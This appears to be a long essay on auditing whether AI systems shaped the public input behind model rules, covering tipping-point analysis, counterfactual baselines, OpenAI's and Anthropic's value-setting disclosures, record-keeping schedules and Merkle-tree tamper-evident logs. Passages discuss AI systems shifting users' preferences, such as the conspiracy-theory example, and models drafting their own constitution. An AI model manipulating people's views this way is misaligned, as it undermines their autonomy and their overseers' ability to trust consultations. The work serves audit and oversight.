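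In this invented example, the gap between users and non-users is also 14 points. Anyone who took that gap for AI's effect would conclude that AI had shifted views exactly enough to create the majority. But the majority would have existed without AI if users were even slightly more favourable than non-users to begin with, and would not have existed if they were slightly less favourable.

Richardson and colleagues trace this kind of argument to work from 1959 on smoking and lung cancer. Sceptics could suppose that some hidden factor caused both smoking and lung cancer. Jerome Cornfield and his co-authors replied that such a factor could explain away the link only if it was at least as strongly associated with lung cancer as smoking was, which made the sceptics' explanation much harder to believe.

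Clinical researchers use tipping point analysis when patients drop out of a trial. *Tipping Point Sensitivity Analysis for Missing Data in Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2025) describes how analysts make steadily more pessimistic assumptions about the missing patients who received the new treatment, or more optimistic ones about those who didn't, until the trial's conclusion changes. They can't just pick the assumption that fits the data best, because models with quite different implications for the missing results can fit the observed results equally well (National Academies, *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials*, 2010).

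"How much would it take?" is a more useful question for an auditor than "was there influence?", mainly because she can answer it. Two auditors with the same survey and decision rule will calculate the same tipping point, which is the consistency that ISAE 3000 requires of criteria. Readers can compare the tipping point with the effects that experiments have measured, and use it to see which results are fragile. If only 520 people had said yes, a net shift of 20 users, or about 3 points, would have been enough to create the majority, and the developer would have had good reason not to base a rule on it.

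A tipping point depends on how the developer uses the count. If the developer had promised to act only on support above 55%, AI would have needed to move just 50 users, or 7 points, to change the decision. The calculation also treats the count as the basis of the rule, so it would miss the condition that the sorting software dropped in the earlier example. A high tipping point doesn't show that AI had less influence. An effect of 14 points might be implausible for a single conversation but not for several years of daily use.

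### Which counterfactual?

Y(0), treated so far as a definite but hidden answer, depends on what "without AI" means. Holland stresses that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) apply this to AI, arguing that anyone who claims a system influenced a person has to say what the influence is relative to. Their baseline is how the person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing, which they acknowledge is difficult to pin down in practice.

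#### No AI at all

People had views on euthanasia long before chatbots, so one can at least imagine what they would think about it in a world without AI. But the developer's question, whether AI assistants should share their opinions, would not arise if assistants did not exist, and an auditor would have no public view to compare with the survey. Holland's framework requires that each person could have been in either condition. A respondent could have been a non-user, but in a society that had never heard of assistants, she could not have considered how they should behave.

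The no-AI counterfactual avoids this contradiction because it removes AI's influence on people's answers, not AI itself. But the auditor then has to decide whether first-hand experience of AI counts as influence. Someone who has used an assistant for a year knows what it is like to get its opinion, and may also have grown used to it. An auditor who removes that experience compares the survey with the views of people who know less about the subject, but keeping it also keeps the influence of habit.

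The auditor also has to decide what would take AI's place. A woman who couldn't ask an assistant about euthanasia might ask her doctor, search the web or never think about it, and her view could differ in each case. A narrower counterfactual is easier to define. For example, the auditor could ask what respondents would have said if this developer's assistants had declined to discuss AI opinions for the past year and had sent users to a page of ordinary search results. Nobody can observe that either, but the developer could test a version of it on future users.

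#### A balanced AI

Another option is to compare the developer's assistant with one that presents the issue evenly. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) does something similar for software that chooses what people see online. It uses random recommendations to approximate having no recommender, and flags systems that shift users' preferences in a significantly different way from this baseline. According to the paper, its list of safe shifts is unlikely to be complete, so the method will sometimes penalise a harmless system.

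This baseline makes sense even for questions about AI, since both assistants can exist and a developer could randomly assign new users to one or the other. But balance is hard to define. An assistant that presents both sides and withholds its own view may be balanced on euthanasia, but its behaviour already follows one answer to the question of whether assistants should share opinions. There is no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, because a system that produced random text would not be an assistant. The comparison therefore measures the difference between two AIs and does not detect any influence they share.

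#### Informed reflection

An auditor might instead ask what people would endorse after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over. Deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people study an issue and discuss it before answering, are a practical way to approximate this. This baseline works for questions about AI, and it handles honest learning more sensibly than the no-AI counterfactual does. If 120 people changed their minds after careful reading with an assistant and would stand by their new view on reflection, the auditor would not treat the change as something to correct.

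However, this test no longer measures AI's influence. An uninformed public could fail it without ever having used AI, and a heavily influenced public could pass. Reflection may not lead to a single answer either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that informed preferences are a useful target when people change their minds because they learn something, but not when their values change, because the new values needn't be better informed than the old ones. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) describes a similar difficulty when people's moral judgements shift over time: developers should take account of legitimate changes and may want to ignore illegitimate ones, but they need to know what caused each change to tell them apart.

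Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with the example of Bob, whose AI can expose him to conspiracy theories. Before he sees any, he wants the AI never to show them to him, but once he believes them, he wants it to always show them. Each version of Bob endorses his own preferences, and the same mathematics also fits a story in which the influence seems welcome. The researchers compared eight ways of deciding which preferences an AI should serve. Each one either risked rewarding undesirable influence or was so cautious that the AI's best option was often to do nothing.

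*Constructive Alignment* raises a more basic doubt, which is that if people form their preferences partly through interacting with AI, an auditor may have no earlier preference to recover. Many respondents have probably never considered whether an assistant should share its opinions, and some will form a view only when asked. For these people, Y(0) is the view they would have formed under other conditions, and it may depend on how the question is worded or whom they last spoke to.

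As with other audit criteria, the choice of baseline can determine the result. Suppose 600 people said yes, but 480 would have done so without AI's influence, 560 after using a balanced assistant, and 620 after informed reflection. An auditor would conclude that AI created the majority only if the first figure were the baseline. A developer that chose its baseline after seeing these figures could pick one that cleared it, so the audit's criteria should fix the baseline before the survey begins.

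## Documents: what value-setting exercises have disclosed

An auditor first has to know what happened in the consultation, whatever baseline she chooses, and the easiest evidence to get is what the developer has written about it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published accounts of how they chose values for their models. She can mark each step in these accounts where an AI system wrote, ranked, sorted or judged something.

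### The 2023 precedent

Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt to take a model's principles from the public. Participants wrote statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's, and researchers edited the results into a constitution. Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and the other on one written by its own staff. The training was otherwise identical, so Anthropic could attribute differences in the models' behaviour to the constitutions.

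This design tests whether a public's text changes a model, which a written account alone can't establish, but not whether AI influenced the text itself. Such influence was a smaller worry in 2023, within a year of ChatGPT's release, because participants were still new to AI assistants. For the same reason, any original statements and votes that survive from that period could be valuable to later auditors.

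### OpenAI's study of 2025

By August 2025, when OpenAI published its collective alignment study, AI had a part in most of the work. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, around a third of them in the United States. Participants had to read English but could explain their choices in their native language. Each person reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people can disagree about the ideal response. For each prompt, they ranked four answers, explained their ranking, scored ready-made criteria for judging the answers and wrote their own. OpenAI didn't ask them to read the Model Spec.

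To compare these preferences with the Spec, OpenAI built a Model Spec Ranker, a reasoning model instructed to rank the same four answers according to the Spec. When the ranker used GPT-5 Thinking, people agreed with it about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI turned disagreements into proposed changes to the Spec, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside.

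OpenAI's account is detailed enough for an outsider to list who or what carried out each step:

| Step | Who or what carried it out |
| --- | --- |
| Selecting the prompts | OpenAI researchers, from synthetic prompts |
| Writing the four answers | AI models, including GPT-4o |
| Ranking the answers and explaining the ranking | Participants |
| Ranking the same answers according to the Spec | GPT-5 Thinking |
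| Matching conversations to sections of the Spec | GPT-5 Thinking |
| Proposing changes to the Spec | A reasoning model in one method, a researcher in the other |
| Checking proposals against participants' answers | Reasoning models |
| Revising proposals and deciding which to adopt | OpenAI staff |

Participants could choose only among the four answers that models had written. OpenAI tried to make three of them cover a range of realistic opinions, but participants could express a view missing from all four only in their explanations or their own criteria. In the more automated of the two methods, a model then read those explanations too.

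The 80% figure compares people with one model's interpretation of the Spec, and OpenAI acknowledges that the ranker's earlier training on human preferences probably affected that interpretation. The ranker may sometimes have agreed with participants because it had learned what people tend to like, rather than because the Spec favours the same answer. If so, the figure overstates how close the Spec is to public opinion.

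An average can also hide poor agreement on some prompts. If people agreed with the ranker 90% of the time on three-quarters of the prompts and 50% of the time on the rest, the overall figure would be 80%. If the figure is based on choices between two answers, a ranker that chose at random would score 50%. An auditor would also want to know how often two participants agreed with each other, because no single rulebook can match everyone in a divided public.

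OpenAI did not ask the participants to review its final proposals, and it says that its interpretation may not perfectly match their intent. For the changes that a researcher proposed, it had a reasoning model judge whether people's explanations supported the change, contradicted it or didn't address it. The model in effect answered for the participants, and asking them directly would probably have been a stronger check. If the fictional developer had shown its unconditional rule to 50 randomly chosen respondents, it would have reached about seven or eight who wanted the assistant to set out the other side first.

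OpenAI lists legitimacy among the study's limitations. It worries that an update process with many automated parts may not be legitimate enough, because people find those parts harder to interpret. This concern is separate from capture, since it would arise even if every automated step were accurate.

OpenAI released its public input data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets, so outsiders could check some of the automated work by repeating the ranking with another company's model. This would be useful because OpenAI says the results can change with the model. OpenAI's internal review is harder for outsiders to check. Staff weighed participants' preferences against product plans, safety policy and risks that the data couldn't reveal, such as mass manipulation, and they were less likely to change the Spec's higher-ranking rules. OpenAI describes two areas where it did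 not adopt proposals and cites practical challenges, but an auditor would need access to the internal discussion to judge those decisions.

She would also need the study plan as it stood before the study began. OpenAI's post describes the study after the fact, so she can't use it to check whether OpenAI departed from the plan.

### Claude as a contributor to its own constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that lists five named people and "several Claude models" as its authors. According to the acknowledgements, the models gave feedback on drafts and in many cases wrote first-draft text for the human authors.

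Anthropic sought this involvement. It hopes Claude will endorse its values on reflection, partly because it expects merely imposed values to be brittle. It promises to seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that might affect the model, and says it would like to develop more formal ways of doing so. An auditor therefore couldn't treat a model's contribution as a breach of Anthropic's process, and could only ask how large it was.

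The published record gives much more detail about the people than about the models. Amanda Askell wrote most of the document, Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts of the sections on honesty and hard constraints, among others, and Chris Olah drafted much of the material on Claude's nature. Anthropic also names 16 outside commenters. In the acknowledgements, it doesn't identify which Claude models took part, what staff asked them or which passages they first drafted. An auditor can't tell from this record whether Claude drafted a remark about style or a paragraph on when an AI should accept human correction.

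Once the text is finished, Claude also ranks responses and writes example conversations and replies for training, as Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains. If a model has a slightly odd idea of what "balanced" means, that idea could enter the constitution through a first draft and the training data through a related model's rankings. An auditor who compared the rankings with the text might find them consistent, because both would have the same slant.

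None of this makes the constitution a case of capture as defined earlier, since Anthropic doesn't present it as the result of a public consultation. But a developer could easily use the same drafting method on public answers. Anthropic already collects such answers. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) describes a survey of 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries. If the company draws rules from such a survey, an auditor should note that every respondent already used Claude, so there are no non-users for even a rough comparison.

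The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, would like Anthropic to promise that it will always consult Askell and the latest Claude Opus model about changes to the constitution, and disclose when it overrides either of them. This would produce a useful list of disagreements, but the suggestions that staff accept matter more to an auditor worried about AI influence, because those are how a model changes the text.

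### Tracing a change through the Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec has a longer public history, so an auditor has more to examine. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, published with the February 2025 version, reported that early public studies had informed some changes, though they did not yet reflect a broad range of perspectives. In March 2026, OpenAI explained that any employee can propose a change, that dozens have contributed text, and that "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. In that explanation, OpenAI did not name the people who approved particular rules or say whether models helped with the drafting.

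OpenAI uses AI to help test whether models follow the Spec. It wrote the test prompts and scoring guides with help from models such as GPT-5, and at least one researcher reviewed each prompt. A grader model then uses the guides to decide whether an answer complies. The compliance score therefore depends on AI at several points, with a human check on at least one of them.

The revision of 29 October 2026 shows how hard it can be to follow one rule over time. OpenAI reorganised the guidance so that models could use judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision added material on context, human agency and social norms, and retired most of the detailed style guidance. The revision kept a default that bears directly on the fictional developer's question. The model should approach questions objectively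 unless a user explicitly asks for a particular perspective, and not infer that wish from what it thinks the user wants to hear.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found that OpenAI had moved or reworded many passages, often piecemeal. One entry in OpenAI's changelog reads, "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Users can now override this principle, which previously had the highest level of authority. The entry gives neither a reason for the change nor the name of whoever approved it. Mowshowitz mentions that Claude Opus thought the change had no practical effect, so AI had a part even in this outside reading of the record.

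Guidance on loving humanity and being curious used to have its own sections in the Spec, and OpenAI cut it back as part of retiring style guidance. Mowshowitz also objects to that label, because he thinks these are values, not style. Whoever is right, an auditor who relied on the developer's summary of its changes might never look at a deletion labeled as style, so she should compare the texts herself.

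Suppose she wants to know what happened to a change that OpenAI adopted after the 2025 study. She can compare versions to find out when the words appeared and whether they remained after the reorganisation. To connect them to the participants, she also needs a record that links the passage to the answers that led to it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI has invited people to say where they disagree with the new Spec's balance. An open invitation can turn up problems that staff have missed. But respondents are self-selected and can easily have an assistant write their comments, so a count of the responses would be poor evidence of what the public thinks.

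### What developers leave out

Outside these exercises, developers disclose much less about how they choose values. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed about three years of public documentation for six model families: OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. It checked each family's documents for answers to the same ten questions, including who decided on the model's objectives, which objective takes priority when they conflict, how the developer selected its human raters, and whether it filtered their ratings.

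All the developers aimed for some version of helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. They often left unclear who had the authority to decide on these aims, and rarely explained which should take priority. They usually described how raters compared answers and how training used the results, but gave few details about the raters' selection, training and backgrounds, or about how prompts were chosen and data was filtered.

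One of the fullest and oldest disclosures is a 2022 paper on a forerunner of ChatGPT, in which OpenAI researchers reported using 40 contractors, more than half of them in Southeast Asia. The researchers acknowledged setting the objectives according to their own preferences and, by proxy, OpenAI's. They told the contractors to put helpfulness first when rating training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. For GPT-4 and later models, Chalkidis found no further information on who the raters were or how they were to rank the objectives.

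Anthropic's researchers took another approach in 2022 and mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. The raters supplied part of the definition, so an auditor can't know how the developer chose its values without knowing who the raters were. Similarly, as developers replace human ratings with AI-generated data, an auditor needs to know which model made the judgements and what instructions it was given.

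Chalkidis's survey relies on research papers, technical reports and model cards, and it predates Claude's current constitution and the latest Model Spec. Companies may also keep good internal records that they don't publish. The survey can therefore show what outsiders are unable to check, but not how carefully anyone made the decisions.

### What the law requires

The law fills only part of this gap. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation of their key design choices, the reasons for them, what they are optimising the model for, and where the training data came from and how they selected it. Under the Act's timetable, these duties applied to new models from August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026.

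A provider would find it hard to explain what it optimises a model for without mentioning a document like the Model Spec. But the Act doesn't specifically require providers to record who chose the values, whether anyone consulted the public, or how AI was used in any consultation. Regulators can request the full documentation, but the public is entitled only to a summary of the training content.

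Two California laws that took effect in January 2026 require related disclosures. One requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they use synthetic data. The other requires large frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. A developer could comply with both without explaining how it turned 1,000 survey answers into a rule. For now, an auditor of value-setting will probably rely on the developer to provide most of her documents voluntarily.

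### A documentation schedule

The developer and the auditor could settle in advance which documents the developer will keep. The gaps in the published exercises suggest eight:

| Record | Doubt it answers | Doubt it leaves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every draft of the questions and answer options, with its author | Did AI word them? | Did the wording change the answers? |
| Recruitment: selection method, invitations, refusals and dropouts | Did the developer pick a convenient sample? | Would the people who refused have answered differently? |
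| Participants' AI use | How many people could AI have influenced directly? | What would they have said without it? |
| Model versions, settings, prompts and outputs | What did each AI system do? | Would another model have done the same? |
| Source records | Did a summary drop or distort anything? | What had shaped the answers beforehand? |
| Rejected proposals, with reasons | Did staff keep only the changes they liked? | Which proposals did nobody make? |
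| Approver of each change, with the material they read | Did a person take responsibility? | Did that person think independently? |
| Participants' responses to the draft rule | Does the rule match what they meant? | Had AI influenced what they meant? |

The first draft of the question wording matters as much as the last. If a staff member edits a model's suggestion, the final document may carry only her name, so the developer should also keep the suggestion and the instruction that produced it.

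The recruitment record should cover everyone the developer invited, not only those who answered. If the developer invited 5,000 people to get its 1,000 answers, the other 4,000 may have had different views. An auditor can compare the two groups on age, country or education but won't know how the people who didn't answer would have voted.

The developer should ask participants which AI products they use, how often and for what, and whether they used AI to answer the survey itself. A single yes-or-no question would group someone who tried a chatbot once with someone who talks to one every night. The developer should put the questions about AI use last, so that they don't affect the main answer.

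Better records of AI use can change the tipping point. In the fictional consultation, the tipping point was 14 percentage points if AI could have influenced all 700 users. Suppose the records show that 300 of them had tried an assistant only once or twice. If AI could have influenced only the other 400, it would have had to shift them by 25 points, which is harder to believe. This calculation depends on people remembering their use correctly, and it leaves out any indirect influence.

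The record of each AI system should include its outputs as well as its instructions, because the same model can give different results on the same task. Ideally an auditor could also rerun the step, but only if the model still exists. Anthropic has made an unusual promise to preserve the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of every model it has deployed or used significantly in-house, except in extreme cases, for as long as the company exists. It made the promise partly out of concern for its models' welfare, but it also means that an auditor could in principle ask Anthropic to repeat a sorting job years later.

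Source records are the most valuable item on the list because an auditor can use them to check most of the later processing. With the original explanations, for example, she could recover a condition that the software had dropped from every summary. Since these explanations may include private details, the developer can give the auditor the complete file and publish a version without those details.

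Rejected proposals can reveal a pattern that isn't visible in the adopted ones. Suppose a model suggests 40 changes and staff adopt ten, all of which give the assistant more freedom. From those ten alone, an auditor might conclude that the public wanted a freer assistant. If most of the other 30 would have restricted it, she would want to see the staff's reasons for rejecting them. The reasons may be good, since a rule that looks sensible in a single conversation can be dangerous across millions. The list of proposals would still omit any idea that many participants expressed but neither the model nor the staff picked up, so she would have to look for those in the source records.

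For each approval, the developer should record the approver's name, the date and what the approver read. Someone who had seen only an AI summary of the answers would have had little chance of noticing the lost condition. In the public version, a job title may be enough in place of the name.

Showing participants the draft rule would fill the gap that OpenAI acknowledged in its study. It is also the only item that requires the developer to return to participants after collecting their answers, which adds cost and delay. A developer could limit the cost by asking only a random sample. The question should be specific, such as whether the rule leaves out a condition that participants consider essential, because people may approve a vague summary without noticing what is missing.

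The developer creates and stores nearly all of these records. An auditor who receives them two years later can compare them with one another and might find a contradiction left by a careless edit, but she would find none if someone had edited the records carefully.

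## Tamper-evident logs and cryptographic commitments

When a developer holds the only copy of its records, careful edits go unnoticed. The developer can remove much of the resulting doubt by publishing a short code computed from each record (a cryptographic hash) as soon as the record exists. If anyone changes the record later, it will no longer match the code, so other people can detect the tampering, although the code doesn't prevent it.

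### Hashes and commitments

The code is a hash. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, which for the common function SHA-256 is 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, while a file with one comma changed gives a completely different one. Auditors also rely on nobody being able, in practice, to find two different files with the same hash. Advances in computing and mathematics can change that. *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* (2019) notes that an older function, SHA-1, was a reasonable choice in 1995, but that by 2017 researchers could produce two files with the same hash. A developer whose records have to last for decades should hash them again with a newer function while the old one is still secure.

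Publishing a hash creates a cryptographic commitment. If the fictional developer writes its analysis plan in February, it can publish the plan's hash on 1 March and keep the plan itself private, so that respondents don't tailor their answers to it. In June it gives the auditor the plan. She hashes the file, and if the result matches the published hash, she knows that this exact plan existed on 1 March.

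A developer could write five plans, publish a hash of each, and reveal only the plan that gave the result it wanted. So the auditor needs a complete list of the developer's commitments, which is one reason to keep them in a single numbered log. A hash also proves only that the plan existed by the time the hash was published, so the developer could have written the plan after running a private pilot survey.

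### A tree of eight entries

A developer could hash its whole log as one file, but anyone checking a single record would then need all the others. A Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle introduced in 1979, avoids this. Imagine a log with eight entries. The first four are the question wording, the analysis plan, a random seed (a number that determines which written reasons staff will sort by hand) and the instructions for the sorting model. The other four are the first responses to arrive. The software hashes each entry to get h1 to h8, then joins neighbouring hashes and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash is left:

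h12 = H(h1, h2), h34 = H(h3, h4), h56 = H(h5, h6), h78 = H(h7, h8)

h1234 = H(h12, h34), h5678 = H(h56, h78)

root = H(h1234, h5678)

The root depends on every entry. If someone changes entry 6, then h6, h56, h5678 and the root all change too.

The woman who gave the response in entry 6 can check that it is in the log without seeing anyone else's response. She has her response and the published root, and the log's operator sends her an inclusion proof, which consists of three hashes: h5, h78 and h1234. She hashes her response to get h6, combines it with h5 to get h56, adds h78 to get h5678, and adds h1234 to get the root. If her result equals the published root, her response is in the log exactly as she gave it.

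A consistency proof shows that a log has only grown. Suppose the auditor saved the root, H(h1234, h56), when the log had six entries. The log now has eight, and the operator sends her h1234, h56 and h78. She checks that H(h1234, h56) matches the old root and that H(h1234, H(h56, h78)) matches the new one. If both match, the first six entries are unchanged and in the same order, and the operator has only added to the end. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021), a technical specification, gives the general rule for building the tree and both proofs for a log of any length.

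Doubling the length of a log adds only about one hash to an inclusion proof. For the 1,000 responses in the example, a proof needs at most ten hashes, or 320 bytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events and needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that any one event was present. In the older method, a hash chain, each hash covers one entry and the hash before it. Checking an entry requires every link between it and the latest hash, which would take about 800 megabytes for the same log. A whole chain for 1,000 responses takes up only 32 kilobytes, so either method would do. The tree's smaller proofs would matter if a developer also logged the huge number of comparisons that raters make during training.

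### When the operator keeps two histories

The best-known use of these trees is Certificate Transparency. Web browsers rely on certificates to confirm who a site belongs to, so a wrongly issued one could let a criminal impersonate a bank. The companies that issue certificates therefore enter them in public logs, where site owners can look for any they didn't request. According to *Right to History* (2026), which applies the same design to AI agents' actions, the system now protects billions of certificates. The logs help because a site's owner knows which certificates are hers, though, as Laurie and colleagues explain, they don't stop anyone from issuing a bad one. Respondents are in a similar position, since each knows what she answered.

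Both kinds of proof check entries against a root, but they don't establish that everyone has the same root. Suppose the true result in the example were instead 480 yes and 520 no. The developer builds one tree with all 1,000 answers and uses it to send every respondent a valid inclusion proof. It builds a second tree without 41 of the no answers and shows that one to the auditor. The log she sees passes every test and shows a yes majority of 480 to 479.

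Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but leave the remedy outside their specification. The basic remedy is for readers to compare roots. The operator signs each root, so two conflicting signed roots for a log of the same length are evidence it can hardly disown, unless it claims someone stole its signing key. The operator also has to maintain the deception indefinitely. As *Transparent Logs for Skeptical Clients* points out, a reader who has seen the false history will require every later root to be consistent with it, so comparing roots with another reader even once, at any time, would expose the operator.

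Readers may never meet, however, so some logs use witnesses. A witness is an independent party that remembers the last root it signed and signs a new one only after checking a consistency proof between them. *NovaFabric* (2026), a system for recording what AI agents do, adopts this defence for its own logs. How much protection it gives depends on the number of signatures that readers demand. If there are M witnesses and readers accept only roots that N of them have signed, two conflicting roots must have at least

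2N − M

signers in common. An honest witness never signs both, so a developer that wants two histories has to corrupt at least that many. With two signatures out of three, one corrupt witness is enough. With four out of five, the developer needs three, but the log stalls whenever two witnesses are offline.

Split histories have occurred in practice. *Upcoming CT Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2016) announced that Google Chrome would stop accepting a log run by Izenpe because it had presented two conflicting views of its tree. Izenpe had used the same signing key for a test system and the real one. *Upcoming Log Removal* (Sleevi, 2017) reported that a log run by Venafi had also presented conflicting views after a cloud outage, and Chrome dropped that log too. These cases show that outside monitoring can catch a split and that a split can happen without fraud. They are weaker evidence that monitoring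 would catch a deliberate split, because neither operator was trying to hide anything.

A developer may be able to use existing witnesses instead of recruiting its own. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 small devices, run by trusted custodians around the world, that can witness almost any log. TrustFabric, the team behind the network, is part of Google, so an auditor of Google's own value-setting would want other witnesses as well. For a single consultation, a simpler option may be enough. Crosby and Wallach mention printing the root in a newspaper, and the developer could also email it to all 1,000 respondents.

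### Logging a consultation

Commitments and logs are useful to an auditor only if the developer makes its entries at the right time. For the fictional consultation, the order could be:

1. Before inviting anyone, the developer logs the questions, the analysis plan, the random seed, and the version and instructions of each AI model it will use. The plan includes the level of support needed for a rule and the baseline for judging AI influence. Witnesses sign the root.
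2. As each response arrives, the developer logs it and sends the respondent a signed receipt.
3. When the survey closes, the developer publishes the new root and the number of responses before anyone analyses them.
4. During the analysis, the developer logs every AI output, human edit, draft and approval. It publishes the final root together with the rule.

The last step produces a provenance log, a dated record of who or what made each change.

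Fixing the seed in advance stops the developer from trying different seeds until one selects 100 easy reasons for staff to sort. But the developer would still know from the start which entries it had to handle carefully. The auditor can prevent this by choosing a second number after the survey closes and combining it with the seed, so neither side can control or predict the selection.

With these entries in place, several kinds of fraud become detectable:

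| Fraud | What exposes it | What the check depends on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer writes its plan after seeing the answers and backdates it | The plan doesn't match the hash under the first root | Someone outside the company kept that root |
| The developer drops answers it dislikes | A respondent has a signed receipt, but the developer can't give her an inclusion proof for the published root | Respondents keep their receipts and check them |
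| Staff reword an answer | The new text doesn't give the logged hash | Someone hashes the text again |
| Staff change the sorting model's instructions and hide the first version | The original instructions are still in the log | The auditor compares them with the ones staff used |

Not every respondent has to check. If the developer drops 41 "no" answers to create its majority and 50 randomly chosen respondents test their receipts, the chance that at least one finds her answer missing is about 88%. With ten respondents, the chance is only about 34%. The signed receipt also settles any resulting dispute, because the developer can't deny having issued it and a respondent can't forge one. A developer could still discard an answer before logging it, so the survey should tell people to expect a receipt immediately and whom to contact if none comes.

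An auditor of AI influence will be most interested in the entries where an AI system took part, and Crosby and Wallach's design includes a way to find them. Software flags each such entry, and every hash above it in the tree carries the flag too. The software includes the flags in what it hashes, so nobody can remove one later without changing the root. The operator can then prove to the auditor that a list of flagged entries is complete by showing that every branch left out has no flag. The method can't find an entry that someone should have flagged but didn't.

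Someone has to carry out these checks because, as Crosby and Wallach write, "tamper-evidence requires auditing." An operator that knows nobody will ever test a root can alter the entries beneath it without risk. Valsorda's *Building a Transparent Keyserver* compares an unmonitored log to a backup that nobody has tried to restore. A developer could advertise its tamper-evident log for years without anyone requesting a proof, so an auditor should ask how many people have checked the log and what they found.

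### What a flawless log leaves out

Even a flawless log can't reveal the 120 people whom AI had moved from no to yes before the survey, because it records their answers as they gave them.

An entry can also be false from the start. Crosby and Wallach guarantee only that nobody can secretly alter or hide an entry after it is correctly inserted, and they accept that people may insert garbage. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how cryptography and AI can support each other, gives the example of a person who generates text with AI and retypes it in an editor that certifies human authorship. A staff member could do this with the question's wording, and the log would name her as its author. The developer could also invent 100 respondents who all say yes. Their answers would pass every check in the table, and the auditor would need recruitment records,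 preferably from an outside firm, to discover that the respondents don't exist.

Some activity is also never logged. A manager might discuss the draft rule with a chatbot on his own phone. Staff might run the sorting model 20 times and log only the run they like. The auditor can't treat a missing entry as evidence that something didn't happen unless the work could be done only through software that logs it automatically.

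Special hardware can fill part of this gap. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a design for a task similar to sorting public responses. The model runs in a sealed area of a processor. The processor signs a statement of which model, scoring guide and instructions it loaded, which application it received and what output it produced. Outsiders can then confirm that the approved model produced this output from this application, which an ordinary log can't establish. But staff could still run the model 20 times, get 20 valid statements and present just one, unless the system forced every run into the log.

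A log makes lying riskier even when it can't expose the lie. Whoever enters a false statement has to sign it without knowing what evidence will turn up later, and can't quietly withdraw it. If a lawsuit revealed the manager's chatbot conversation two years later, the log would still contain a dated claim that people alone had written the rule.

### Keeping answers private

Publishing the hash of an answer can reveal the answer. When the only possible answers are yes and no, anyone can hash both words and see which result matches. Adding personal details to the record barely helps. Eighty ages, 200 countries, two sexes and two answers make 64,000 combinations, which a laptop can try in under a second. *AIREP* (Abak, 2026), a protocol for signed records of AI decisions, warns that hashes of guessable content are open to this attack.

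The solution is to add a salt, a long random string that is different for each record:

commitment = H(salt, answer).

An outsider would now have to guess the salt too, and with 128 random bits there are about 3 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Two people who both said yes also get different hashes. The developer gives the salt to the respondent with her receipt and to the auditor with the source records, so either can check the answer. The salt doesn't help the developer cheat, because to change the answer the developer would have to find another combination of salt and answer with the same hash.

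Salts also help the developer delete a respondent's data at her request, even though entries can't be removed from the log. If the log contains only salted hashes, the developer can erase the answer and the salt from its own files. The hash stays in the tree but reveals nothing, and everyone else's proofs still work. Keeping the text of answers out of the log also prevents anyone from using the log to publish abuse that nobody can remove.

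However, erasure creates a gap in the audit. Valsorda, whose project is a public directory of encryption keys, cautions that losing an original record looks the same to outsiders as refusing to hand it over. If 30 of the 1,000 answers are missing, the auditor can't tell whether respondents asked for their deletion or the developer wanted to hide them. She can still tell that the majority doesn't depend on them, because even if the developer had counted all 30 as yes when they were really no, 570 people would have said yes. The developer should log each deletion request anyway, so that she can compare the number of requests with the number of missing answers.

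### Audit logs and bills of materials for AI

In 2026 several projects adapted these methods to AI, though none was designed for public consultations. The software library described in *AuditWeave* (Nakrani, 2026) may come closest to what an auditor of value-setting needs. It records the steps of AI-assisted work in a single hash chain so that a reviewer can trace a conclusion back to its evidence, much as an auditor would trace a rule back to the answers behind it. Nakrani measured the library's speed and its ability to detect tampering. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) focuses more on who controls the log. It anchors records of AI agents' actions on a public blockchain, because a log's operator can't be relied on when it is a party to the dispute. A developer that hosts the log of its own consultation is in that position, although witnesses could solve the problem without a blockchain.

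Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (Beshane, 2026) describes a prototype that issues signed receipts for an AI system's policy decisions. It handled about 27,000 requests a second when it issued receipts before the records were safely on disk, but only about 240 when it waited for the disk. Waiting would be a serious burden for a busy chatbot, but a consultation could log all 1,000 answers this way in just over four seconds. Building and signing a tree of 100,000 records took about a tenth of a second. Beshane also acknowledges that the software released with an earlier paper on the project did not reproduce that paper's performance claims, so auditors have good reason to test a logging system before relying on it.

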